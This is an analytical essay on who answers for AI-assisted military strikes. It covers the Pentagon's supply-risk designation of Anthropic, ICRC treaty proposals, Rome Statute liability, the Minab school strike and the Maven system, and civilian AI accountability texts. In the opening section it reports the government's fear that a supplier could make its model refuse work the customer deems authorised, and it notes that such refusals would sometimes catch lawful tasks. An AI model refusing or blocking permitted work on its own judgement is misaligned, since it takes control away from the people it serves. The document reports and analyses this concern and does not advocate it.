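Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that selling them for that purpose would endanger soldiers and civilians. The company is well placed to know this, and a supplier that knew it and kept quiet would deserve some of the blame for a wrong strike. In response to fears of sabotage, an Anthropic executive told a court that the company couldn't alter or switch off Claude once the military had it running. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could have bought another model, and that the law required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures than a supply-risk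 label, which is usually kept for companies from adversary countries. Anthropic also argued that the government was punishing it for its opinions.

A federal judge in California accepted that last argument in August, in a case about a parallel designation under a different statute. The judge found it hard to believe that the Pentagon really feared sabotage, because it had kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately afterwards. On 25 September, however, the appeals court in Washington upheld the March designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The rulings rest on different statutes, so they conflict less than they seem to. The statute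 in the California case covers adversaries who might sabotage a system, while the one in the Washington case doesn't require a bad motive (杨, *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*). Anthropic said after the appeals ruling that it disagreed and was considering further review (Huamani 2026).

The appeals court was deciding a question of procurement law, so its ruling does not settle whether a model like Claude is fit to choose targets or how much a usage restriction would achieve. A supplier controls how it trains and tests the model, what it discloses about the model's limits and what it puts in the contract. But it usually cannot see a classified operation, so it may never learn that a customer has broken the contract. It cannot judge whether Holt's strike is proportionate, because it knows neither the military advantage she expects nor who lives near the warehouse. A ban on autonomous warfare would probably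 not cover her strike, since a human approves it.

A supplier could instead train the model to refuse certain tasks, which works even when nobody from the company is watching. The government feared exactly this, with some reason, because a model that refuses unlawful strikes will sometimes refuse lawful ones that look similar. The supplier's executives can also decide how the next version behaves, even if they cannot alter the one now in use.

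NSPM-11 settles the matter in the government's favour for future contracts. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. This simplifies responsibility in one respect, because if the Pentagon insists on every lawful use and on sole control, it cannot later blame the supplier for the use it chose. The supplier is still responsible for honest testing and disclosure. Directive 3000.09 then becomes the main American limit on autonomous weapons apart from the law itself, so the content of the unpublished revision matters more.

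### Whether existing law is enough

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the ICRC asks states for a treaty with three main limits.

The ICRC wants a ban on using an autonomous weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as IHL requires. If Holt doesn't know what the munition will do among logging trucks, she cannot really direct it at a military objective. The ICRC presents this proposal as a way of applying the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

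The second limit would be new law. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents a person. A launcher remains a lawful target from one minute to the next, but a soldier stops being one when he or she surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. A weapon that targets soldiers would have to recognise raised hands, and tell someone crawling for cover from someone crawling because of a leg wound. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violating the law. It also expects them to spread to police forces, whose officers may use lethal force only as a last resort, and to armed groups and criminals. The ban would depend on what the weapon is designed to target, so the munition could still attack a launcher with its crew inside.

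The third would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while but returns to carrying civilians before the strike. This restriction would allow an autonomous weapon to attack Holt's launcher, but a person would have to select her warehouse, because it is a military objective only while somebody keeps rockets there.

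The United States and several other military powers reply that existing law already covers these concerns. It forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks with any weapon, so a commander who fires an unpredictable munition into a crowded town breaks the law whether or not a treaty mentions autonomy. Legal reviews, rules of engagement and military discipline put the law into effect. A fixed ban would also exclude some lawful and possibly humane uses, such as defending an isolated post at night against infantry when there are no civilians for miles. A machine may also one day recognise surrender better than a frightened young soldier does, and a ban would then lead to more deaths.

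The reply is persuasive on predictability, where the ICRC itself says that it is mostly spelling out existing law, but weaker on the targeting of people. The defenders of the isolated post still have to accept the surrender of attackers who give up. The prospect of better machines is a reason to let a ban be amended later, but it doesn't justify trusting the present ones. A ban on certain targets is also much easier to check, because an inspector can find out what a munition is built to detect before it leaves the factory. Under existing law, an investigator has to work out what Holt could reasonably have known that evening, from records that may not exist.

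The claim that command structures suffice also depends on armies doing the reviews, tests and record-keeping, which outsiders can seldom confirm. The American position is not entirely consistent. According to 谭's report, American and Russian diplomats pushed in September to delete the Geneva draft's requirement that these weapons work predictably and reliably, although the Pentagon's directive still requires American weapons to "function as anticipated".

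## Establishing who answers after an unlawful or mistaken strike

Suppose Major Holt approved the strike on the warehouse, but the building was a clinic. A charity had moved in three years earlier, and the software still relied on older reports. The strike killed eleven people, though Holt had sincerely believed she was destroying a rocket store.

An investigator would normally ask first whether Holt committed a crime, and then whether her superiors are liable for it. If neither charge succeeds, the investigator can turn to the state's responsibility, and after that to military discipline and civil claims. An honest mistake usually defeats a criminal charge but is a weaker defence against everything else.

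### Individual criminal responsibility

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), contains the best-known list of war crimes. Under Article 25, a person can be guilty of a crime for committing it, alone or with others, or for ordering, encouraging or helping with it. Software causes little difficulty here, because the law can treat it as a tool. If Holt had sent her loitering munition into a street where she knew there were only civilians, the fact that the munition had picked the victim would not excuse her.

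The difficulty is Article 30, which requires intent and knowledge unless the Statute provides otherwise. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it will follow "in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have read that phrase to require virtual certainty, and have held that recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is not enough. Holt would deserve severe criticism if she needlessly gave the munition the larger search area, but the resulting 55 per cent chance of an attack on a civilian truck is far from virtual certainty.

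For the clinic, a prosecutor would have to prove that Holt intentionally directed the attack at a civilian object, and therefore that she knew it was not a military target. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it removes the required intent or knowledge. The mistake does not have to be reasonable, although judges may refuse to believe an absurd one. This leniency is justified because soldiers decide on poor information while other people are trying to kill them, and a rule that made every wrong guess a war crime would punish many who had done their best.

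Automation makes it harder to prove what a person knew, because it spreads information across people and systems. The charity may have told a liaison officer about the clinic, and the officer may have updated one database while the software read another, so that Holt saw only a label. A civil court can treat an organisation as knowing everything its staff knew, but a criminal court cannot convict Holt by adding the liaison officer's knowledge to her own. Software can also help the prosecution. A log entry showing that Holt opened the charity's notice ten minutes before she approved the strike is better evidence than anyone's memory of a conversation in a command post.

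### Command responsibility

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders liable for crimes by their forces. It looks promising for cases involving automated systems because it covers commanders who should have known about a crime as well as those who did. In this case, a prosecutor has to prove every element against the colonel who commands Holt.

| Element | In the case of the clinic | What automation changes |
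|---|---|---|
| The accused was a military commander, or effectively acted as one | The colonel commands Holt's unit | Nothing |
| The accused had effective command and control over the forces | The colonel can give Holt orders and punish her | Another command may run the database that caused the error |
| Those forces committed a crime under the Statute | Holt would have to be guilty of one | Software cannot commit a crime, and Holt lacked intent |
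| The crime resulted from a failure to control the forces properly | The colonel let officers approve targets without checking them | The prosecutor must link general carelessness to this crime |
| The accused knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit such crimes | The colonel had received complaints about wrong labels | Complaints about software show knowledge of errors, not of crimes |
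| The accused failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes, or to report them | The colonel neither suspended the software nor reported the errors | A remedy may be easier to identify, such as switching the software off |

The charge against the colonel fails because Holt committed no crime. "Should have known" lowers the standard for holding a commander responsible, but only when subordinates acted criminally. If Holt's staff had known that the list was full of clinics and attacked them anyway, and the colonel had ignored it, Article 28 would clearly apply, whether or not software had drawn up the list.

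The last element is difficult even without software. The ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a former vice-president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in 2016 for murder, rape and pillage by his troops. Its appeals judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because they thought the trial judges had not properly considered the limits on what a distant commander could do.

### State responsibility

The state is easier to hold responsible because no individual has to be guilty. Under the general rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. It must then stop the conduct and make reparation, for example by rebuilding the clinic, paying compensation or formally acknowledging the wrong.

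A strike by regular forces is easy to attribute to the state. Holt's act is the state's act even if she exceeded her orders, and the software's recommendation is part of how she reached her decision. The United States is therefore responsible for violations by its armed forces, as Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* explains. Its responsibility does not depend on which database was wrong or which company built it.

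Breach depends mainly on whether the attackers did everything feasible to verify the target, as Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires. The liaison officer's knowledge now counts, because the liaison officer and Holt belonged to the same armed force. Automation can also raise the standard, because a planner whose software could compare every target with recent maps in a few seconds cannot easily claim there was no time to check.

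Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake breaks the law. According to one response on Just Security to a critical letter about the Iran war, it does so only if it was unreasonable in the circumstances. If so, a state that checked properly and was still wrong owes the victims nothing, however many there are.

Even when the law is clear, victims may have no court that can hear their claim. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between two states only if both have consented, and victims cannot sue there themselves. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, Iran sued the United States under two treaties. The case ended in 1996 with a settlement in which the United States admitted no legal liability. The settlement included US$61.8 million for the families of 248 Iranian victims, who received US$300,000 for each victim who had earned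 a wage and US$150,000 for each who had not.

### Military discipline and civil claims

Military disciplinary law can punish carelessness, which the Rome Statute mostly does not cover. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code of the US armed forces, punishes dereliction of duty, even when it results from neglect. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) calls Article 92 a more realistic basis than the Rome Statute for holding individuals accountable, because prosecutors need only prove that a legal duty existed and that someone culpably neglected it.

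The duty has to be definite enough to enforce. If an order requires two analysts to check recent imagery before any strike on a building, an investigator can find out whether they did. If it tells staff to use "appropriate judgement" when they review software's recommendations, each of them can argue that the review was appropriate. An armed force that adopts new software without writing down how to check its output therefore makes its staff harder to discipline. The people who decide whether to bring charges also belong to that force, and may have chosen the software.

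Civil claims rarely get far in American courts. The statute that lets people sue the federal government for negligence excludes claims that arise from combat in wartime or that arise abroad. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people on the Iranian airliner sued the government and companies that had helped build the *Vincennes*'s combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed both claims, reasoning that neither the government nor the companies owed a duty of care to people the ship fired at in combat, even by mistake. Families are left with voluntary condolence payments in amounts the military decides.

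### What is known about the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during the school day. *The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026) reports that the school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, whose navy had stopped using the school building some years earlier. An article on Just Security describes the attack as the deadliest single US strike for civilians since 1991.

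The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran, which reported on 17 September, carried out the most thorough public investigation. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), an activist outlet's article, gives the main findings and quotes the report at length. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school a short time apart, and the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first. The mission concluded that the building was the intended point of impact and that the damage did not come from a stray missile or from the attack on the base.

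The number of deaths is still uncertain. The mission reported at least 156, while Iranian state media reported 168. In every account, most of the dead were children.

The missile's American origin is well established. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, conceded on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Rona wrote in March that the Pentagon had conceded responsibility, but in September AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reported that the Trump administration had not directly accepted it. These accounts may differ because admitting that the missile was American does not amount to admitting legal responsibility.

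The evidence about why the school was struck is much weaker, because nearly all of it comes from unnamed people describing an unpublished inquiry. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* summarises reports in *The New York Times* that planners mistook the school for a military base because their data was out of date. The internal inquiry reportedly found no fault with the technology and attributed the strike to a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime".

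Bloomberg's sources attributed a larger role to the software, according to a second-hand account in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). They said military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that the Maven Smart System then recommended it for attack on the first day. Maven, made by Palantir, combines intelligence and helps staff draw up target lists. The sources also alleged that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, and that it had cut the time spent on these lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts.

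These accounts are compatible. An old label may have caused the error, Maven may have passed the label on, and staff working quickly may not have checked it. A clerk with a card index could have passed on the same label, but probably could not have handled so many targets in a day. *AI, international law, and the Minab test* reports that Maven helped American forces carry out more than 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours. Völkerrechtsblog gives this as a reason to doubt that an investigator can separate human error from the systems that shape what people see and decide.

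Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus also believes that a human made the final decision, but EconoTimes presents this as his assessment, not as knowledge from the inquiry. Even if all these statements were true, they would do little to establish who is responsible, because a human can make the final decision on the basis of a wrong recommendation, as Holt did.

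The Pentagon's inquiry could settle the matter, but the Pentagon has kept it secret. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report of a delay and notes that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and Representative Jason Crow asked again in October. Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still released nothing by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

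### Applying the routes to Minab

On the public evidence, a criminal charge over the Minab school attack would probably fail for lack of intent. Bill Boothby, a former British air force lawyer, writes in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) that the attack appears to have breached the rules against directing attacks at civilians and civilian objects. But he adds that it would be the war crime of attacking civilians only if someone intentionally directed it at them with the required knowledge. Nobody has published evidence that anyone who approved the target knew it was a school.

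The UN mission, by contrast, found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026), this finding rests on a "reckless failure of target verification". Recklessness doesn't require proof that anyone knew about the children, and relying on it has some support in case law, since the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it as sufficient for unlawful attacks on civilians.

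It has two weaknesses. First, the usual example of an indiscriminate attack is one not directed at any specific military objective, such as shelling a whole town. The missiles that hit the school were aimed at one building, which suggests a mistaken attack more than an indiscriminate one. Second, the Rome Statute contains no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, and judges at the International Criminal Court normally require more than recklessness. Rona thinks the mission could have argued its case better. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) is more critical, although it also calls the war an act of aggression.

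The ICC does not currently have jurisdiction either, because neither Iran nor the United States has joined it. Iran could accept its jurisdiction over crimes on Iranian territory, but that would also expose Iran's own officials, whom the same UN report accuses of crimes against humanity, to prosecution. The Security Council could refer the case, but the United States could veto the referral.

Command responsibility would fail along with the individual charge, because a commander's guilt depends on a subordinate's. Command responsibility could become relevant if the inquiry found that someone had recognised the school and gone ahead with the strike.

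The state's responsibility is much easier to argue. The missile was American, the building was a school, and the UN mission described it as clearly identifiable. The United States could still argue that its forces took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake. Judging that argument would require knowing when anyone last checked the label, whether Maven displayed that date, how long staff spent on the target, and whether the specialists in civilian harm would normally have reviewed it. If a recent satellite image showed a playground and nobody looked at it, the mistake was not reasonable.

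The UN fact-finding mission on Iran called for full compensation and an independent investigation, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Its report is not legally binding. Shalev writes that the investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. The White House dismissed the council's work as "unserious nonsense", and the State Department refused to give the findings any credibility.

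For individuals, that leaves discipline under American military law. An April article in Lawfare argues that investigators should ask whether forces had kept their "no-strike" lists up to date, and whether Hegseth's dismantling of the offices that reduce civilian harm helped to cause the attack. If the dismantling did contribute, the officer who approved the target would be a convenient scapegoat for a decision made by someone far more senior, much as Rafaela Vasquez was for Uber's.

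### Kunduz and Kabul

American forces had made similar mistakes without AI. In Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015, the crew of an American gunship was looking for a building that the Taliban had seized. The aircraft had moved to avoid a suspected missile, which made its sensors less accurate, and the target coordinates led to an open field. The crew then chose the nearest large building that seemed to match a description from the ground. It was a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which had sent the hospital's location to the US military. Forty-two people died, according to *"Mistakes" in War* (2024), and the American commander in Afghanistan told a Senate committee that the strike was a mistake.

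In Kabul on 29 August 2021, drone operators followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they believed its driver was preparing a bomb attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation and had been carrying water containers. The strike killed him and nine other people, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, at first called the strike "righteous", and the Pentagon admitted the mistake only after journalists challenged its account.

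| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attackers apparently believed | The Taliban held the building | The car carried a bomb | The building belonged to the Revolutionary Guard |
| Reported source of the error | Wrong location, confused descriptions, equipment faults | Confirmation bias and poor communication | An old label, and possibly over-reliance on Maven |
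| Findings | Redacted report after almost seven months | Main findings presented after about two months | Unpublished after nine months |
| Discipline | Administrative penalties for 16 people | None | None announced |
| Criminal charges | None | None | None announced |

The Kunduz investigators found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. General Joseph Votel, who presented the report, said they had not committed war crimes because they had not known they were attacking a hospital. The penalties included reprimands and removal from command. Families received about US$6,000 for each person killed, a small fraction of what relatives of the *Vincennes* victims received. After the Kabul strike, an Air Force inspector found no violation of law, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted a recommendation to discipline nobody.

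Three cases cannot prove much, but they suggest that automation is not the main reason so few people answer for such strikes. The intent requirement ruled out war-crimes charges over Kunduz before Maven existed, and in each case the armed force that carried out the strike investigated itself. More time would not always have helped either, since the operators in the Kabul strike watched their target for most of a day and took each new observation as proof of what they already believed.

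Automation seems to matter more to the number of errors and how far apart the people behind them are. In Kunduz, investigators could question one crew and the soldiers who had talked to it. In Minab, the person who should have corrected the label may have worked in a different agency, years before the officer approved the missile. The software could also have made the inquiry easier if it recorded each change to the target's entry and each person who opened it. Publishing the findings should therefore take no longer than it did after Kunduz.

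### Target recommendations in Gaza

Journalists have reported that the Israeli army knew about and accepted errors in its targeting in Gaza. Yuval Abraham's 2024 report on Lavender relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war the software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army reportedly let officers rely on it after a check of several hundred cases found it right about 90 per cent of the time. The officers also said the army had at times allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant targeted. An earlier article by Abraham described the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings as targets.

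Besides its denial about Lavender, the Israeli army denied having a policy of killing that many civilians for a junior militant, and said that analysts must independently examine each target and confirm that attacking it is lawful. It does not deny using software to produce targets, and its website had described the Gospel as a way to produce them quickly. Outsiders cannot check the figures because neither the database nor the records of individual approvals are public.

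If the 10 per cent error rate were accurate and applied to the whole list, the software had wrongly identified about 3,700 people as militants. An officer who approved one name could still honestly believe that the person was probably a militant, so the criminal charge would raise the same problem of intent as in Minab. A commander who approved the whole process, however, would know that it was almost certain to select some civilians. Whether that knowledge amounts to intending to attack them is unsettled. IHL requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but it sets no numerical threshold for doubt.

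The permitted civilian deaths may be easier to prosecute than the errors. If the army really approved strikes on homes expecting 20 civilians to die for one junior militant, the prosecutor would have to show that the commander knew the deaths would be clearly excessive, but not that anyone misunderstood the software. Launching an attack with that knowledge is a war crime under the Rome Statute. The ICC has jurisdiction over Gaza because Palestine joined the court, though Israel disputes this. Its judges issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant in November 2024, mainly over the restriction of food and other supplies. The announced charges did not concern Lavender or the Gospel.

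### War torts

Most proposals to close the gap try to separate compensation from guilt. In 2016 the law professor Rebecca Crootof suggested that states should be liable for "war torts", serious violations of IHL by autonomous weapons, even if no one acted wilfully. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks. A state would then pay for the clinic without anyone having to prove what Holt knew or that her mistake was unreasonable.

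A 1972 treaty sets a precedent by making a state pay for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, even if it was not careless. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite fell on its territory, Canada claimed the cleanup costs under the treaty, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981.

Extending liability to all weapons was wise, given the strikes in Kunduz and Kabul. If states had to pay only for harm caused by autonomous weapons, the Minab strike might not have qualified, because a human reportedly approved the target. States would also argue about how autonomous a weapon was instead of helping the victims.

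One objection is that rich states would pay and carry on. The United States would owe about US$29 million for Minab at the rates of the *Vincennes* settlement, counting 123 children and 34 adults with jobs and not adjusting for inflation. That would help the families a great deal, but it would hardly deter a country that fires missiles costing around US$2 million each. A defender might also have less reason to move civilians away from military sites if the attacker had to pay for every death. The larger obstacle is that states would have to agree to all this, and those that fight most often have the least reason to. A country could start alone by setting up a domestic fund that pays fixed amounts for confirmed civilian deaths.

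### Duties to investigate, recklessness and suppliers

A duty to investigate and publish the findings would burden states less. Under Additional Protocol I, commanders must already prevent and report violations, and states must search for people suspected of the gravest ones, but no general rule sets a deadline for investigations or requires states to publish the results. The UN talks are the place to decide whether a treaty on autonomous weapons should include such a rule. A useful rule would assign the investigation to someone outside the chain of command that carried out the strike and require a public account within, say, six months. The account could leave out intelligence sources and still state what the attackers thought the target was, when someone last verified it, whether software had recommended it and who had authority to reject it.

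Armed forces object that publication would help the enemy and make witnesses less willing to talk. The risk of helping the enemy is manageable, since the Pentagon published the Kunduz report with names and sensitive details removed while it was still fighting in Afghanistan. Witnesses' reluctance is a more serious problem, because compelled evidence may be unusable in a prosecution, as it was after Robodebt. Investigators should therefore secure the software's logs before they interview anyone.

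*"Mistakes" in War* proposes legal responsibility for recklessness, along with reforms to the systems that produce mistakes. If this rule were applied to automated systems, a commander would be guilty of an offence if she used one despite knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk that it would hit civilians. Holt would be guilty if she sent the munition over the logging road with a 55 per cent chance of hitting a civilian truck and no pressing need to. She would not be guilty over the clinic unless she had some reason to distrust the label. The distinction seems fair, and the rule would cover commanders who approve a system knowing its error rate.

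The offence would also give commanders a reason not to ask how often the software is wrong, since they cannot consciously disregard an error rate they never learned. It would therefore work only alongside the testing and training duties that make commanders learn the error rate before they use a system, with discipline for those who avoid finding out. Critics also fear that officers will hesitate when their own troops need help. Prosecutors could limit this danger by concentrating on decisions made in advance, such as putting an untested system into use, and leaving split-second decisions to military discipline.

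Suppliers are the hardest to hold accountable. The ICC can try only individuals, and an engineer who helps with a crime is normally guilty only if the help was meant to facilitate it. *Koohi* blocks most claims by victims in the United States. Making Palantir pay for every strike that used Maven would be unfair, since the military chooses the targets and may have supplied the wrong label. But a supplier that knew its software presented ten-year-old entries as current, and did not tell the customer, had the best chance to prevent the error. The state could pay the victims first and then recover the money from the supplier under the contract. Victims would not have to prove which company was at fault, and the supplier would have a reason to disclose faults before a strike.

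## Writing the principle into international agreements on civilian AI

International agreements on AI usually cover either civilian or military uses, so one that covers Ana's benefits office will rarely cover Major Holt's munition. Since 2019, governments have agreed several times in civilian agreements that humans remain responsible for what AI systems do. Most of these agreements address the principle in only a sentence or two, so the wording matters a great deal.

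### Choices behind the wording

An agreement has to place the duty on someone. A treaty binds only those that join it, which means states and, if the treaty allows, organisations such as the EU. Ana's supplier would owe her nothing under a treaty until her parliament passed a law to carry it out. Voluntary texts can address anybody, and many address "AI actors", a term the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses for organisations and individuals that play an active part in an AI system's lifecycle, including those that deploy or operate it. In Ana's case it covers the supplier, the benefits office and arguably the caseworker. Unless the text specifies what each of them must do, each can treat the duty as somebody else's.

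Negotiators also choose, sometimes without noticing, between the control reading of the principle, which requires a human to make the decision, and the attribution reading, which requires only that somebody answer for it. An office may try to satisfy the control reading with a caseworker who has seven minutes per file. Under the attribution reading, it can automate every refusal, provided the people it refuses have someone to hold to account.

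A binding duty to take "appropriate measures" can require less of governments than a voluntary promise with precise wording. Governments may also accept stricter wording when nobody can take them to court over it.

The remaining question is who checks that states comply. The strictest option is a court that hears individual complaints, but states seldom agree to one. More often, they report on themselves or discuss one another's reports at a conference.

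### What the voluntary texts require

The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. Several non-members, including Brazil and Argentina, have also signed up to them. Under the accountability principle, AI actors are accountable for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles, according to their roles, the context and the state of the art. The 2019 version did not specify to whom the actors had to explain themselves. Under a separate principle on safety, they were expected to manage risks throughout a system's life and to keep its data, processes and decisions traceable, so that someone could analyse its outputs and answer inquiries.

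The May 2024 revision moved traceability and risk management into the principle on accountability, and added that AI actors should cooperate with suppliers and users where appropriate. Traceable records would help a tribunal that wanted the error figures from Ana's office, though the principle still doesn't specify which forum may ask for them. The revision also replaced "human determination", the 2019 text's example of a safeguard, with "human agency and oversight". This arguably weakened the text, since a person may be able to exercise agency and oversight without determining anything.

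UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, produced the clearest wording. Its 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, when the United States was not a member. Under the Recommendation, states should ensure that people can always attribute ethical and legal responsibility, at any stage of an AI system's life, to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". The word "existing" excludes the electronic persons that the European Parliament had once considered, and another paragraph states that AI systems should not have legal personality.

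The Recommendation accepts that people may hand over control to AI systems in limited contexts, but adds that they should not, "as a rule", cede life-and-death decisions to them. The qualification is sensible, because an implanted defibrillator decides within seconds whether to shock a failing heart, and patients would not want it to wait for a doctor's approval. A separate paragraph requires a human to make the final decision where the effects are irreversible or hard to reverse. This could cover Ana if she would lose her home without the allowance, although her office would probably answer that an appeal can reverse the refusal. Canadian officials face the same argument when they classify a system's impact.

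*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes two tools that UNESCO published to support the Recommendation: an ethical impact assessment and a method for judging whether a country is ready to govern AI. Both tools help governments that want to comply, but they give Ana nothing to use against a government that doesn't.

The UN General Assembly's texts have wider support among states but less content. Its resolution of 21 March 2024, which the United States led and the Assembly adopted without a vote, covers only non-military AI. It encourages human oversight, for example through review of automated decisions, human alternatives or effective redress. Because these are examples, a state could provide only redress after the event and still claim to have followed the resolution.

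In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, states promised to promote "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of AI systems in compliance with international law. A year later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called the compact "the first universal agreement on AI governance". Every UN member took part, but the compact doesn't specify who must be accountable or to whom.

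In 2020, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, Jordan, Kuwait and Pakistan founded the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), a Riyadh-based body whose members are mostly outside the OECD. Its *DCO Principles for Ethical AI* (2025) go further than the OECD in two respects. Developers and deployers must identify the individuals, teams or organisations responsible for a system's outcomes, and humans "shall always be able to control and supersede AI decisions". The principles also warn of automation bias and call for clear thresholds at which a human must step in, whereas the EU's AI Act requires only that overseers be aware of the bias. Unusually for a civilian text, they list military applications among the areas where human judgement must stay central.

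However, the firm wording commits the DCO's members to little. The DCO's secretariat wrote the document, and a disclaimer describes it as general information that need not represent the organisation's views. Parts of the document probably come from the OECD. Its call for mechanisms to "override, repair, or decommission" harmful systems uses almost exactly the words that the OECD added to its principles in 2024.

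| Text | Who bears the duty | Must a human decide? | Force | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | AI actors, according to their roles | No, but safeguards should include human oversight | Voluntary | An OECD committee monitors progress |
| UNESCO Recommendation | States and AI actors | As a rule, in matters of life and death or where effects are hard to reverse | Voluntary | States report on themselves |
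| General Assembly resolution, 2024 | States, and others "where applicable" | No, redress may be enough | Voluntary | Nobody |
| Global Digital Compact | States, which also call on companies to respect human rights | No, but oversight must be "robust" | Voluntary | The General Assembly, in a general review |
| Digital Cooperation Organization principles | Developers and deployers | No, but a human must be able to override | Voluntary | Nobody outside, though there is a self-assessment tool |
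| Council of Europe convention | States | No, but oversight must be "adequate" | Binding once in force | A national oversight body and a conference of the parties |

### The Council of Europe convention

The last text in the table is the only treaty, a framework convention on how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, which drew it up, is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The organisation describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind (Council of Europe, 2026).

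Article 9 contains the principle. Each party must "adopt or maintain measures to ensure accountability and responsibility" for harm that AI systems do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The article doesn't specify the measures, and the words "or maintain" let a government argue that its existing law is enough. The equally authentic French version is better in one respect, because it translates "accountability" as an obligation to give an account, which preserves the distinction that Bovens found missing from French.

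Article 14, on remedies, is more useful to Ana. It has three practical requirements:

- The state must ensure that somebody documents the relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights, gives it to the bodies authorised to see it and, where appropriate, tells the people affected.
- The information must be sufficient for those people to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by" the system and, where appropriate, its use at all.
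- People must have an effective way to complain to the competent authorities.

The words "substantially informed by" avoid the trouble that "solely" causes in the GDPR, so Ana's office could not escape Article 14 by pointing to the caseworker's click. The option to contest the use of the system is also valuable, because it could let Ana challenge the 75 per cent threshold as well as her own refusal.

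The article covers remedies only for human rights violations, though, and only to the extent that a state's other international obligations already require those remedies. A wrongly refused benefit is not always a human rights violation. Ana would have a good case if the software treated women or lone parents worse than others without justification. If it was merely wrong about her brother, she might have only her ordinary appeal.

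Article 15 requires effective procedural guarantees for people whose human rights an AI system significantly affects, but does not list those guarantees. The explanatory report suggests human review before or after the decision, by people with the competence, training and authority to do it. That would bring the treaty close to the control reading. But the Council of Europe states there that the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, so Ana's lawyer could cite the suggestion but not rely on it. Article 15 also asks states to seek to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system instead of a human. This helps someone talking to a chatbot more than someone scored by software she never interacts with.

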